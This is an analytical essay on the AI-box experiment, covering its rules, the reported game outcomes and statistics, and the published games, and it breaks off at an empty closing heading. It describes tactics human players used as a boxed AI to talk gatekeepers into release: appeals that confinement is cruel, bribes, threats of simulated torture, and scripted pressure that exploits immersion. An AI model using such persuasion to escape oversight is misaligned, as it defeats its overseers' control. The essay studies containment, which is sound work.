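# The AI-box experiment and role-play as evidence about AI

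## The question the AI-box experiment was meant to settle

The AI-box experiment is a role-play between two people over a private text chat. One plays an artificial intelligence that its makers have locked in a computer. The other plays the gatekeeper, the only person who can let it out, and starts out determined not to. The AI player has a couple of hours to change the gatekeeper's mind using only words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, ran the first two trials in March and July 2002. He played the AI, and both gatekeepers agreed to let the AI out. The players kept the conversations secret.

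Yudkowsky set up the trials to answer people who thought they had a simple way of making a very clever machine safe.

### Keeping an AI in a box

An AI box is a setup in which an AI can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as text that a person reads. Its appeal is that the makers could question a machine much smarter than themselves, take their time reviewing the answers, and act only on the ones they trusted.

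In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) reported the view of Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, that people could confine superhuman devices and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of subjective time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. His argument relies on the difference in speed and doesn't specify the method of escape.

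A box can involve much more than a guard at a terminal. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on the subject lists cutting the AI off from all machinery, wiping its memory at intervals, encrypting parts of its program, and surrounding it with a virtual world in which any hostile intentions would show up first. But an AI is useful only if somebody can hear from it. Dan Fabulich (2000) made this point in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, a mailing-list reply to James Rogers, who favoured hard limits on an AI's computing resources and thought that even a constrained AI would be extraordinarily useful. Fabulich replied that an AI with no means of communicating is a giant space heater, and its owners might as well shut it down. If the AI can communicate, it can ask to leave, and Fabulich expected it to succeed eventually, especially if its pleas reached a wider public, because he could not picture a liberal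 democracy holding out for ever against a prisoner who begs for just a web browser.

### The dispute

Yudkowsky had been making the same case for years, in stronger terms. In November 1999, in *Re: Asimov Laws* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that he was almost certain any superintelligence could get out simply by talking to its creators. He argued that any oath a guardian had sworn would rest on reasoning and emotions, which a sufficiently able mind could alter. He added that he could not do this himself, though he gave himself perhaps a 10% chance with a cooperative and very intelligent target.

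A few weeks later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, made the claim depend on how much smarter the machine was than its guard. He imagined an AI four times as smart as himself on an isolated computer with a text terminal, with himself as a guard absolutely determined to keep it in. He thought that might be a fair fight for a while, but he expected to lose in the end unless he took a sledgehammer to the box. Against something far more powerful, he thought he would have no chance. He also wrote that in real life he would let the AI out immediately, because he was its friend and thought release was the correct decision. So in 1999 he did not think a gatekeeper who gave in had necessarily been tricked, since the gatekeeper might have reached what Yudkowsky took to be the right answer.

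By July 2002, Yudkowsky had heard the same exchange often enough to write it up as a dialogue, which he posted to a mailing list (*AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky 2002). One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other answers that a superhuman AI (called "transhuman" in the texts of 2002) would just convince them, whatever the hardware, because humans are not secure. The first says he can always say no and cannot imagine anything that would change his mind. The second offers to play the AI for at least two hours and to pay ten dollars if he fails.

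At least four claims run together in this exchange and in what people have since made of it:

- (a) I cannot imagine being persuaded to let the AI out.
- (b) No words could persuade me to let it out.
- (c) A superhuman AI would probably persuade a gatekeeper.
- (d) Boxing an AI is useless.

The advocate of the box moves from (a) to (b) without distinguishing them. His opponent asserts (c) and treats (d) as settled. Yudkowsky's stated aim was to challenge the advocate's side. When Michael Wiik called the experiment ridiculous and asked what it would prove, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that people kept telling him they could not imagine anything an AI might say to convince them, and that the point was to show they were wrong.

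### The protocol

The two trials that made the experiment known had two agreed conditions, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then drew on his experience to write the fuller rules that people now associate with the experiment. He says he had voluntarily followed the AI player's half of them in both trials, and that he wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half earlier.

Before the experiment, the players post their agreement to a public forum, along with the handicap, the sum the AI player pays the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper does not release the AI. The handicap was $10 in the first trial and $20 in the second. Yudkowsky would play only against people who advocated a box as a way to contain superhuman AI and who said they could not imagine being persuaded to let one out.

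The two then meet in a private chat channel. The gatekeeper has to listen for at least two hours, and the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to stay. According to Yudkowsky's message of 8 July 2002, the second trial lasted around four hours. The gatekeeper has to take a real part in the conversation, so they may not turn away to listen to classical music. They also may not declare that any plea for freedom will trigger the destruction of the hardware, at least until the minimum time is up. That rule takes away the sledgehammer, which Yudkowsky in 1999 had thought was his only reliable defence.

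Within the chat, the AI player may lie and may ignore the ethical limits that people normally observe in argument. The AI character can promise the gatekeeper anything, but the person playing it cannot offer a real reward, such as $100 after the test, or hire thugs. The handicap is the only material stake allowed.

The person playing the AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Getting the gatekeeper to type "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count. Nor does it count if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a nanotechnology factory or grants a supposedly read-only internet connection, even if a real AI could plainly use either one to escape.

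One person, the gatekeeper, has the sole power and the recognised right to decide whether to let the AI out. Yudkowsky granted that a real AI might get out by talking to a night janitor with a phone, but the experiment does not test that. The gatekeeper may relay objections from imaginary friends for the AI to refute, but may not consult real friends or make the AI argue before a simulated committee.

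The rule that newcomers probably find oddest is that the AI player decides the results of simulated tests. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and the cure is real within the game. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, he finds whatever the AI player says he finds. If he asks for a week to think it over, the AI player can type that the week has passed. Without some such rule, a gatekeeper could stall for two hours by asking for things that no human can produce. In return, the gatekeeper doesn't have to justify his decisions. He may argue logically or illogically, simply refuse, or drop out of character, and he may answer anything the AI player invents by saying that he doesn't care.

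If the gatekeeper releases the AI, he reports it afterwards, with a digital signature if he has one; otherwise the AI player reports the failure. The gatekeeper also settles any dispute about the rules. This was Yudkowsky's answer to Wiik's worry that the AI player might cheat. The AI player cannot win without the gatekeeper's own message, and getting the gatekeeper to consent to a breach of the rules would also show something. Neither player reveals anything but the outcome unless both agree, partly so that onlookers cannot convince themselves they would have seen through the argument. A trial is closed if the players publish only the outcome, and open if they publish all or most of the conversation.

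These rules make the trial harder for the AI player than reality would be in one respect, since a real AI could win through the blueprint or the janitor. They also make it easier, since a real gatekeeper could walk away, call a colleague or test the cancer cure on a patient. Later players have wanted changes, and one of them, writing as Tuxedage, drew up alterations in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Yudkowsky wrote that the parties are trying to resolve a disputed question, not play a fair game, and that if one side has no chance, that is an answer.

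Although he sometimes used the words "experiment" and "simulation", he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that was better than no evidence.

### What one release could show

Three terms help describe what an anecdote like this is worth as evidence, and one example can illustrate all three. Suppose a man says that no door-to-door salesman could ever sell him a vacuum cleaner, and then one evening he buys one from a door-to-door salesman.

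The man's purchase is an existence proof, a single case that refutes the claim that something can never happen without showing how often it happens. It shows that he was wrong to say "never", but not how many doors the salesman knocked on that day.

Suppose the man's wife wonders whether this salesman is exceptionally gifted or ordinary. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of her evidence. It is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Say a gifted salesman would sell to a man like her husband six times in ten, and an ordinary one twice in ten. The ratio is then three, so the purchase should triple her odds that the salesman is gifted, for example from one to nine to one to three. But if her husband had wanted a vacuum cleaner all along, either salesman would have made the sale, so the ratio is close to one and the purchase should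 barely change her odds.

External validity is the extent to which a test result holds in the real situation the test represents. If the sale had taken place at a training day, with the husband playing a customer for a ten-dollar stake, she would have to ask whether he would have spent his own money at his front door.

A release bears most directly on claim (b), that no words could persuade me. The rules leave the AI player only words, so a gatekeeper's release of the AI shows that (b) is false of him. One release also refutes the general belief that anyone who has resolved to refuse can keep refusing. It doesn't refute (b) for the next person, who can always reply that he is harder to persuade.

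It matters, though, that the gatekeeper had really resolved not to let the AI out. Hal Finney (2002), in the same thread, was impressed by the trials and said he would never have believed that apparently firm people could change their minds so quickly. He also asked how committed they had been, and what they had imagined would go wrong if they gave in. He suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and supply him with reasons to refuse. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to the protocol page as a recommendation. There is some reason to doubt the gatekeepers' commitment. According to a forum user, Arepo (2011), in *AI in a box*, one of the two gatekeepers of 2002 had thought it unlikely that he would let the AI out, and only the other had said he did not think it possible. If so, only one of them had ever asserted (b).

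A release shows that (b) does not follow from (a), which was enough for Yudkowsky's declared purpose. The gatekeeper met an argument, or some other use of words, that he had been unable to imagine. Claim (a) itself may still have been accurate, since it is only about what the speaker could imagine.

The experiment can support or weaken claim (c), about what a superhuman AI would probably do, only by degrees. Because a human played the AI, a release supports (c) to the extent that ability at this task grows with intelligence. The strength of that support depends on the likelihood ratio, which nobody can work out without some idea of why the gatekeeper gave in. A refusal is only weak evidence against (c), because a much abler mind might succeed where a human failed. A single release shows that release is possible, but (c) is a claim about how often it would happen.

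A release gives very little support to claim (d), that boxing is useless. Colin Hales had doubted that an AI able to argue its way out would ever be in a box. Yudkowsky (2002) mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, and called all such schemes moot if one could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. A single release shows only that one person did not keep it in. Yudkowsky's own list of possible variants includes a committee whose members must all agree, which is a different box and perhaps a better one.

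Claim (d) could be true even if every gatekeeper kept the AI in the box. When Brian Atkins called inevitable escape far-fetched, Yudkowsky (1998) raised four objections, only one of which was about persuasion. The others were flaws in the software, physical attacks on the hardware of a kind that cryptanalysts already practised, and the loss of speed, which he guessed might give less scrupulous groups a ten-year lead. Later debate over (d) is largely about such technical and practical problems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the strong claim that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, and cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether running them would harm humans. The theorem does not concern gatekeepers, and because it covers arbitrary programs, it does not rule out establishing that a particular program is safe.

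*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Yudkowsky's trials as a test of the worry that an AI might escape. It still treats confinement as a tool for developing and testing safer systems, but not as a long-term solution. Even the sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue accepts that a box might work for an AI less intelligent than a human.

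## Reported outcomes of the trials

Yudkowsky played the AI five times, and three of his gatekeepers let him out. Other people have reported about forty more games under widely varying rules. Most of the reports are forum posts by a player in the game, and nobody has kept a complete list.

### Yudkowsky's five games

The gatekeepers in the two trials of 2002 were Nathan Russell, in March, and David McFadzean, in July. McFadzean knew that Russell had given in, but told Yudkowsky beforehand that this was not proof. Both gatekeepers announced their defeats on the SL4 mailing list, on 8 March and 5 July respectively, according to the references in *AI-box experiment*, an article on a sceptical wiki.

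Yudkowsky described the other three games in his 2008 essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (reproduced on Read the Sequences). People had started offering him thousands of dollars, up to $5,000, if he could talk them into letting him out. He thought they were curious and doubted they sincerely believed that even a superhuman AI couldn't persuade them, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose, won the first game, lost the next two and stopped. He wrote that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose, and that losing wrecked him for that day and the day after.

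Forum users later identified the three gatekeepers as Carl Shulman, who let him out, and Russell Wallace and D. Alex, who did not. The wiki article quotes Wallace as saying that he took the question of release seriously but was never on the verge of agreeing to it.

In the first two games, Yudkowsky paid $10 or $20 if he failed, and Russell and McFadzean risked no money of their own. In the later games, the gatekeeper paid if he gave in. Yudkowsky also relaxed his entry condition by accepting challengers who were merely curious.

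Yudkowsky never added these games to his page about the experiment. He still gives the number of trials there as two, so anyone who reads only that page will think the AI was released every time.

### Corwin's 26 games

Justin Corwin played far more games than anyone else, but his are the worst documented. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, he played 26, all without a time limit. He approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. The wiki doesn't list how many times he was released. It includes only the statement that he and Yudkowsky had got out on "many - but not all" occasions, and LessWrong's current page on the subject has the same phrase.

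The closest thing to a number comes from a commenter's memory of a series of games by one blogger, posted under one of Tuxedage's reports. The commenter warned that this memory was "extremely fallible" and that the blogger might have made it all up. The commenter recalled that the blogger played several kinds of AI, some completely honest and some perhaps less intelligent than a human. By this account, every gatekeeper let the AI out except one, a fundamentalist Christian who considered artificial intelligence immoral as a field and refused to discuss release past a certain point. Another reader then linked to a July 2002 post in the SL4 archive, which seems to be Corwin's report.

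If the commenter was correctly remembering Corwin's series, Corwin got out in 25 of 26 trials. That figure combines a total from a wiki with a recollection that the commenter distrusted, so it should not be included in any tally as fact.

### Tuxedage's games

Tuxedage's games are much better documented because he usually published the stakes, the length and a statement from the gatekeeper. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. That September he played the gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and kept the AI in, then played the AI again and persuaded SoundLogic to let him out.

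By then Tuxedage had rewritten the rules. He read Yudkowsky's protocol as allowing a gatekeeper to type "k" after every message without considering it, or to browse Facebook during the game. He banned both, and thought this raised the AI player's chances very slightly.

Tuxedage also charged for his time. He first asked for $150 whatever the outcome and another $150 if he won, but raised these sums to $300 and $450 because so many people wanted to play. He explained in his next report, *I played the AI Box Experiment again! (and lost both games)*, that he chose the highest bidders.

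One of the two was Alexei, who had called the reported releases "weak sauce" and could not see why people kept letting the AI out. Before the game he worried that the AI player might invent facts that justified release, such as extreme care in the AI's design. At his request, Tuxedage also agreed to let the gatekeeper, instead of the AI player, decide what was true in the imagined world. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day of delay, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody dies. He held out for two and a half hours and then had to leave. Tuxedage thought he himself might have won with more time.

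The other bidder, who stayed anonymous, held out for five hours. He had studied Tuxedage's earlier posts and used what he learned to disrupt the prepared script.

Tuxedage had estimated his chances at 90% against Alexei and 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper. The gatekeepers had put his chances at 2% and below 1%. After winning, they guessed that he would beat an average person 80% and 90% of the time. These guesses show how impressed they were, but nobody has tested him on an average person, because his opponents sought out the game and often paid for it.

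He raised his price again, to $3,000 plus $3,000 for a win, and hoped nobody would agree to it. Later in 2013 he nevertheless reported that two more gatekeepers had released him, DEA7TH in a game over Skype and another anonymous gatekeeper. He gave his record as three wins and three losses, which matches the games he reported only if he left out the one against Fjoelsvider, in which he was the gatekeeper.

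### Other players

lessdazed set out to play a series on the forum LessWrong and collected statements from the gatekeepers before and after. In the first game, Normal_Anomaly kept the AI in. The wager was 50 points of karma, the forum's measure of reputation, but the players halved it because the ending had turned on details that they had not settled in advance.

Two further AI players reported defeats. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the anonymous gatekeeper gave no account of the game because they found it uninteresting. In *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, the AI player dropped the money rule, believing people want to play well without it, and plenty of people applied to be gatekeeper.

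MileyCyrus and Dorikka published the log of their game, which the LessWrong Wiki lists without a result. In September 2015, pinkgothic posted *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, and the title suggests that the AI was let out at least once.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes the most recent game in the record, played in 2024. Datawitch, the gatekeeper, and Ra, the AI player, shared a home and typed from separate rooms. They set no stake, since $20 meant nothing to Datawitch and a sum large enough to matter would have been too much for Ra. They didn't announce the game on LessWrong beforehand, though Datawitch told a few friends. Datawitch had thought losing was impossible but gave in after about four hours.

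The table puts the games together. A dash marks a detail that the players or the lists of games do not give.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Length | Outcome | Who reported it | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to gatekeeper if no release | 2 h minimum | Release | Both | Closed |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to gatekeeper if no release | About 4 h | Release | Both | Closed |
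| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Gatekeeper pays on release; offers up to $5,000 | – | Release | Both | Closed |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | As above | – | Refusal | Both | Closed |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | As above | – | Refusal | AI player | Closed |
| Reported July 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | – | No limit | Number of releases uncertain | AI player | – |
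| By September 2013 | lessdazed | Normal_Anomaly | 50 karma, cut to 25 | – | Refusal | AI player, with gatekeeper's statements | Closed |
| – | MileyCyrus and Dorikka (roles not listed) | | – | – | – | – | Open |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | – | – | – | Refusal | Both | Closed |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | – | – | Refusal | Gatekeeper | Closed |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | – | – | Release | Both; a reader checked the log | Closed |
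| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 on release | 2 h 30 min | Refusal | Both | Closed |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 on release | 5 h | Refusal | Both; Alexei checked the log | Closed |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | DEA7TH | – | – | Release | AI player | Closed |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | – | – | Release | AI player | Closed |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | – | – | – | Release, judging by the title | AI player | – |
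| – | Unnamed | Anonymous | – | – | Refusal | AI player | – |
| – | Unnamed | Volunteer | None | – | Refusal | AI player | – |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | About 4 h | Release | Gatekeeper | Closed |

### Whose word the outcomes rest on

In about half of these games, both players have confirmed the result. Shulman confirmed his years later in a forum comment, where he added that he had intended to be indifferent to the money. When only one player has reported the result, the report is more credible if that player lost, because people seldom invent their own failures. Yudkowsky reported his own loss to D. Alex, Datawitch admitted giving in, and the two unnamed AI players admitted failing. However, a gatekeeper who wants others to worry about AI might have a motive to invent a loss.

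The weakest reports are those that come only from the winner. They include the reports of Corwin's releases and Tuxedage's last two. Tuxedage had already reported losing three times as the AI, which counts in his favour.

Two players can report the same result and still be staging a hoax. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser opened on a role-playing game's forum, a scientist calling himself gambler1650 objected that two players could have agreed to pretend, or could be one person with two accounts. Another member, Arenamontanus, replied that he knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere, but conceded that readers would now have to judge his credibility instead. The evidence is better for two of Tuxedage's games, because a third person read the whole conversation and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules.

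### What three releases in five can tell

Three in five is 60%, but with so few games the true rate could be almost anything. One way to express this is a 95% interval, the range of underlying release rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Suppose that every gatekeeper has the same chance *p* of giving in, and that the games are independent. The probability of three or more releases in five is then

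10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The probability of three or more releases is 2.5% when *p* is about 15%, and the probability of three or fewer is 2.5% when *p* is about 95%. The interval therefore runs from roughly 15% to 95%. The two releases on Yudkowsky's page alone would give an interval of 16% to 100%.

The five games are enough to rule out a success rate near zero for Yudkowsky as the AI player against gatekeepers like these, but too few to tell whether he would succeed one time in five or nine times in ten.

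They also aren't good evidence that money made gatekeepers firmer. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper risked only a small prize, and one of the three in which the gatekeeper stood to pay him. If money made no difference and three of the five gatekeepers were going to give in regardless, there would be a 30% chance that both low-stakes gatekeepers were among them. There are ten ways to pick three gatekeepers from five, and three of those include both low-stakes gatekeepers.

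### Why adding up all the games misleads

Adding everyone else's games appears to narrow the interval. Of the sixteen individually reported games with a known result, seven (44%) ended in release, which gives an interval of roughly 20% to 70%. This count excludes pinkgothic's game, whose result has to be guessed from a title.

Corwin's series is enough to change this result. If he got out 25 times in 26, the combined rate is 32 in 42, or 76%. If "many" meant 14, it is 50%. His series is the largest block of data but has no reliable count, so the combined rate depends mostly on what one assumes about it.

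Even without Corwin, the sixteen games differ too much to be treated as repeated measurements of one quantity. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage account for six of the seven releases and Ra for the seventh, while the other four AI players all failed. A pooled rate therefore depends heavily on how many games each person played. Rules and stakes also changed from game to game, and Alexei's power to decide the facts of the imagined world may have mattered as much as anything either player typed. The interval accounts only for chance variation among similar games.

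The gatekeepers also chose to take part. SoundLogic wanted to find out what kind of argument could persuade him, because he could not imagine one. Someone who intends to answer "no" for two hours has little reason to sign up, let alone pay $300. Tuxedage pointed out that his opponents, unlike Yudkowsky's, already believed they could lose to a real superhuman AI. Alexei put the risk of that at 99% before his game, but he doubted that a human could do it, so his refusal is evidence about a different belief from the one Yudkowsky set out to challenge.

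AI players also chose when to stop. Yudkowsky won his first three games and would have had a perfect record if he had stopped there, but he quit after two defeats. Players who quit because losing is painful will tend to finish on a loss.

The largest gap in the record is probably the games that nobody wrote up, since a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to report. Under Datawitch's post, one commenter who had not reported a "predictable" win as gatekeeper wondered whether others also leave such wins unreported. Two other comments there mention gatekeeper victories, one of them an easy win over a friend in about 2015. None of these games appears in LessWrong Wiki's list. If, purely for illustration, players wrote up every release but only one refusal in four, the nine refusals among the sixteen games would represent 36, and the true release rate would be 7 in 43, or 16%.

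Some releases are missing as well. In September 2013, Tuxedage believed that he and Yudkowsky were the only AI players who had ever won, until a reader showed him an obscure post about another win that his own searches had missed. Gatekeepers who gave in may also prefer to keep it private. But refusals are probably more under-reported than releases, because a release makes a better story.

Several of Datawitch's readers offered to bet on the question. One offered to play gatekeeper against anyone at ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, with a referee both players accepted. This reader predicted that nobody would take the bet. An AI player would break even by winning one game in eleven, and at the pooled win rate of 44% would make an average of about $3,800 a game. A second reader offered a similar bet. A third, who had said there were lots of ways to manipulate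 someone, admitted after seeing the offers that they did not really expect to manage it.

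## What published conversations and players' accounts show

Two pairs of players have published enough of their games for outsiders to follow them from start to finish. One game ended in release and the other in refusal. Adding both to the sixteen games with a known result leaves the release rate at 44%.

### A published release

pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, describes a game played as the AI earlier that year. pinkgothic did not belong to the LessWrong community, spent much of their free time on text role-play, and expected to lose. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, was a regular role-playing partner whom pinkgothic knew as stubborn and, underneath, very compassionate. He put pinkgothic's chances at 0%, since he meant to keep the AI in by any means.

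pinkgothic drafted the arguments a day ahead. Almost all of them led to one final argument, and the plan for delivering that was "improvise; panic". To make the wish to escape easier to act, pinkgothic played from inside a closet, with a lamp, some pillows and a bottle of Coke.

Before they began, the players agreed on a backstory in which Tarwedge headed the project that had made the AI. He hadn't built it himself, but his staff were competent and trusted him completely to judge whether it was a threat. Nobody knew how powerful the AI was or whether it was friendly, which in this community means that its goals match human values. pinkgothic privately played it as friendly.

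Tarwedge opened, and for two hours he set the pace with questions and tasks. pinkgothic had meant to build up to the argument that confinement was cruel, but was nervous and let a mild version slip out almost at once, when the AI admitted that it felt cramped and mainly wanted to leave. The AI then offered Tarwedge some trust and argued that, since he had the right to release it, refusing even to consider doing so made no sense. Tarwedge treated the AI as an early prototype. When it said it would assume he was ethical, he presented himself as unethical. It asked what a being would need to have before he owed it moral respect, and he replied that his ethics were irrelevant to the evaluation. He tried to catch it in an ethical contradiction, and it mostly dodged.

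About an hour and forty minutes in, Tarwedge's computer displayed a restart notice, so part of the log is missing and the players later rebuilt it from memory. Around the same time, the AI insisted on discussing whether he should let it out, and again argued that keeping it in was cruel. Tarwedge began to argue the point, and for the first time pinkgothic was leading the conversation.

The AI then argued that isolation would wear it down until it became useless, and that its owners could get round this by restarting it from a saved copy. It could not know whether they had already done so, and it begged Tarwedge to say that this was the first time. It also suggested that he might be a sadist enjoying its distress. pinkgothic spent the next few minutes afraid that he would agree, since he had played a fair number of sadists. Instead he asked a few more questions, less pointed than before, and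 released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes.

Afterwards, pinkgothic understood Tarwedge to have run out of arguments for keeping the AI in, or to have been unable to return to them. Tarwedge said he had been trying to let the time run out, but then got caught up in his own mistake of discussing release at all. He did not conclude in either account that letting the AI out was the right thing to do.

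He also released the AI too late. The players had agreed that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18, and he let it out at about 19:20. Tarwedge hadn't checked the clock. The release would count under Yudkowsky's original protocol, because the AI player may go on for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. By the players' own deadline, the AI had already lost, but neither of them noticed.

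A colleague called pixie reviewed the session as a neutral party and accepted it as a win. Her one reservation was that the backstory encouraged the gatekeeper to trust the engineers, though she doubted that this had decided the game. pinkgothic felt like a fraud for days and attributed the win to a good approach that was badly delivered. pinkgothic thought the same approach would work on a lot of people, but not on strict consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results. One reader said they would never have done what Tarwedge did, but that somebody would if a boxed AI seemed sentient and not obviously evil.

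### A published refusal

Dorikka's *AI Box Log* is a complete record of a two-hour game in which MileyCyrus played the AI. MileyCyrus said beforehand that the aim was to see what would happen with an oracle AI, one whose job is to answer questions, rather than to win.

Dorikka asked early on whether the AI was provably friendly. MileyCyrus, playing the AI, said no, and Dorikka considered that reason enough to refuse to let it out. Dorikka then asked whether the AI could feel pain. After some evasion, MileyCyrus said that it was sentient, and Dorikka conceded that being stuck in a box couldn't be pleasant. MileyCyrus started to bargain instead of pursuing this point, which pinkgothic had made the basis of a whole game.

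MileyCyrus, playing the AI, offered Dorikka next week's winning lottery numbers for free. Dorikka refused to use them, arguing that a human could not judge the risk and that any proof of the AI's powers only made it more dangerous. The AI replied that people accept small risks from particle colliders and virus research, but Dorikka was not persuaded. After half an hour, MileyCyrus restarted the game as a friendly AI. Dorikka asked why anyone would box a friendly AI and then let someone so cautious decide whether to release it, and said that without an answer it was safest to treat the AI as unfriendly.

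MileyCyrus then argued about the game itself, saying that a gatekeeper who trusts no answer wins only by showing that an oracle is useless, which was the point Yudkowsky had wanted to make. This persuaded Dorikka to take the lottery money, but Dorikka still refused a cure for cancer as too complicated to check. MileyCyrus used the AI player's power over the imagined world to have the gatekeeper fired. Dorikka played the replacement, who was just as stubborn.

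The AI's most ingenious offer was to receive a chance of release equal to half the amount by which it cut the risk of human extinction, so a cut of one percentage point would give it a 0.5% chance. Dorikka countered with one chance in a googolplex, a number with more zeros than the visible universe has atoms, for each batch of lottery numbers. The AI threatened to torture a simulated copy of Dorikka for a billion subjective years, which briefly persuaded Dorikka to keep talking. Dorikka argued that the AI gained nothing by torturing anyone because it could not prove over a text terminal that it was doing so. In the last two minutes both players typed the same digits over and over until the chat connection failed.

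MileyCyrus tried several kinds of persuasion, including bribes and threats, each of them briefly, while pinkgothic tried fewer and stayed with one character and one grievance. The gatekeeper Tarwedge wanted to outplay the AI in character, which kept him inside the story. The other gatekeeper, Dorikka, joked throughout and often stepped outside it. Tarwedge was also playing against a friend. The two games differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

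The backstory may have mattered more than pixie thought. Dorikka's most effective defence was to ask why the AI's makers had let a gatekeeper decide whether to release it. Tarwedge had agreed to an answer to that question before his game began.

Readers of the log disagreed about whether Dorikka had played properly. One objected that a gatekeeper who won't use anything the AI produces has already admitted that the box is not a sufficient safeguard. Another quoted the rule that a gatekeeper may resist by any means, and pointed out that the AI had stayed in the box.

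### What gatekeepers believed before and after

lessdazed wanted to know how likely gatekeepers thought a human and a superhuman AI would be to get past them, before and after playing. On the page that collects the replies, *AI Box Role Plays*, only Normal_Anomaly gave both sets of figures. Before the game, Normal_Anomaly was more than 80% confident of holding out against any human and more than 30% confident of holding out against a superhuman AI. After keeping lessdazed in the box, the figures were 85% and under 10%.

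After winning as gatekeeper, Normal_Anomaly was slightly more confident of their chances against people but much less confident of their chances against a machine. They added that there was a good chance they would have lost if the game had been real. Before the game, the players had not settled details such as how the AI had come to exist and how likely it was to be friendly at the outset.

Other volunteers made only a prediction. One expected that a superhuman AI could easily manipulate them, but doubted that a human could. Another put the chance of either succeeding at under 1%, because "Words are a weak medium for a committed individual". Only one person accepted his challenge but never turned up, though the volunteer repeatedly sat up waiting on Skype for about two weeks.

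Two gatekeepers who did release the AI gave comparable figures in answer to Tuxedage's standard questions. The table shows each gatekeeper's estimate of the chance that a real boxed AI would get out. lessdazed asked about a superhuman AI, whereas Tuxedage's question didn't specify how intelligent the AI was.

| Gatekeeper | Result of the game | AI against this gatekeeper, before | After | AI against an average person, before | After |
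|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal_Anomaly | Refusal | Under 70% | Over 90% | – | – |
| SoundLogic | Release | 30% | 99–100% | 70% | 99–100% |
| Tarwedge | Release | 25% | 90% | 80% | 100% |

Before playing, SoundLogic and Tarwedge both thought an average person would be much easier to persuade than they were. Afterwards, they saw almost no difference. Their later estimates were guesses that followed an intense conversation with another human, so they are better evidence of how the game felt than of what a superhuman AI could do.

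### What players say about tactics

Yudkowsky has said very little about how he won. In his 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, he wrote that there was "no super-clever special trick" and that he did it the hard way. If that is true, his wins probably didn't depend on one brilliant argument.

Tuxedage has said much more, without revealing his arguments. Before playing SoundLogic, who had won all his previous games as gatekeeper, he tried to find out whether SoundLogic was a utilitarian (someone who thinks the right act is the one that does the most good overall) and what might convince him that an AI was friendly. He then wrote a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, ranging from logical argument to pleading to emotional blackmail. He estimated how long each would take and expected to have time for seven or eight at most. When asked how much of this he had tailored to SoundLogic, he said only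 that the share was high.

The script was mainly meant to let Tuxedage present arguments and contradictions faster than the gatekeeper could think them through, and his own rule that the gatekeeper must reply helped. He also relied on the gatekeeper's immersion in the story. About halfway through, he nervously abandoned a planned line of attack for an improvised one, and the immersion broke. SoundLogic later told him that he had been close to giving in at that moment. Tuxedage still won, without using the methods he had saved for last. One of these depended on making the gatekeeper lose his sense of reality, and even thinking about using it made Tuxedage uncomfortable.

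He advised gatekeepers to decide beforehand not to yield whatever happens, to ask the questions themselves, to drop out of character when they need to, and to resist any sympathy for the AI or its player. He thought gatekeepers should win by default. In his own game as gatekeeper, against Fjoelsvider, he talked the AI player into conceding after 80 minutes. He also advised against playing friends, partly because a friend knows which arguments will hurt.

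pinkgothic broke most of Tuxedage's rules for AI players. Tarwedge moved first and kept the initiative for two hours, and pinkgothic gave away the main argument at the start. In hindsight pinkgothic thought the early slip had helped, because the final appeal then seemed to follow from what the AI had already said and did not jolt Tarwedge out of the story. Both winners relied on sympathy and immersion, but they disagree about how much a plan and a fast pace matter.

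### Bored, shaken and unconvinced

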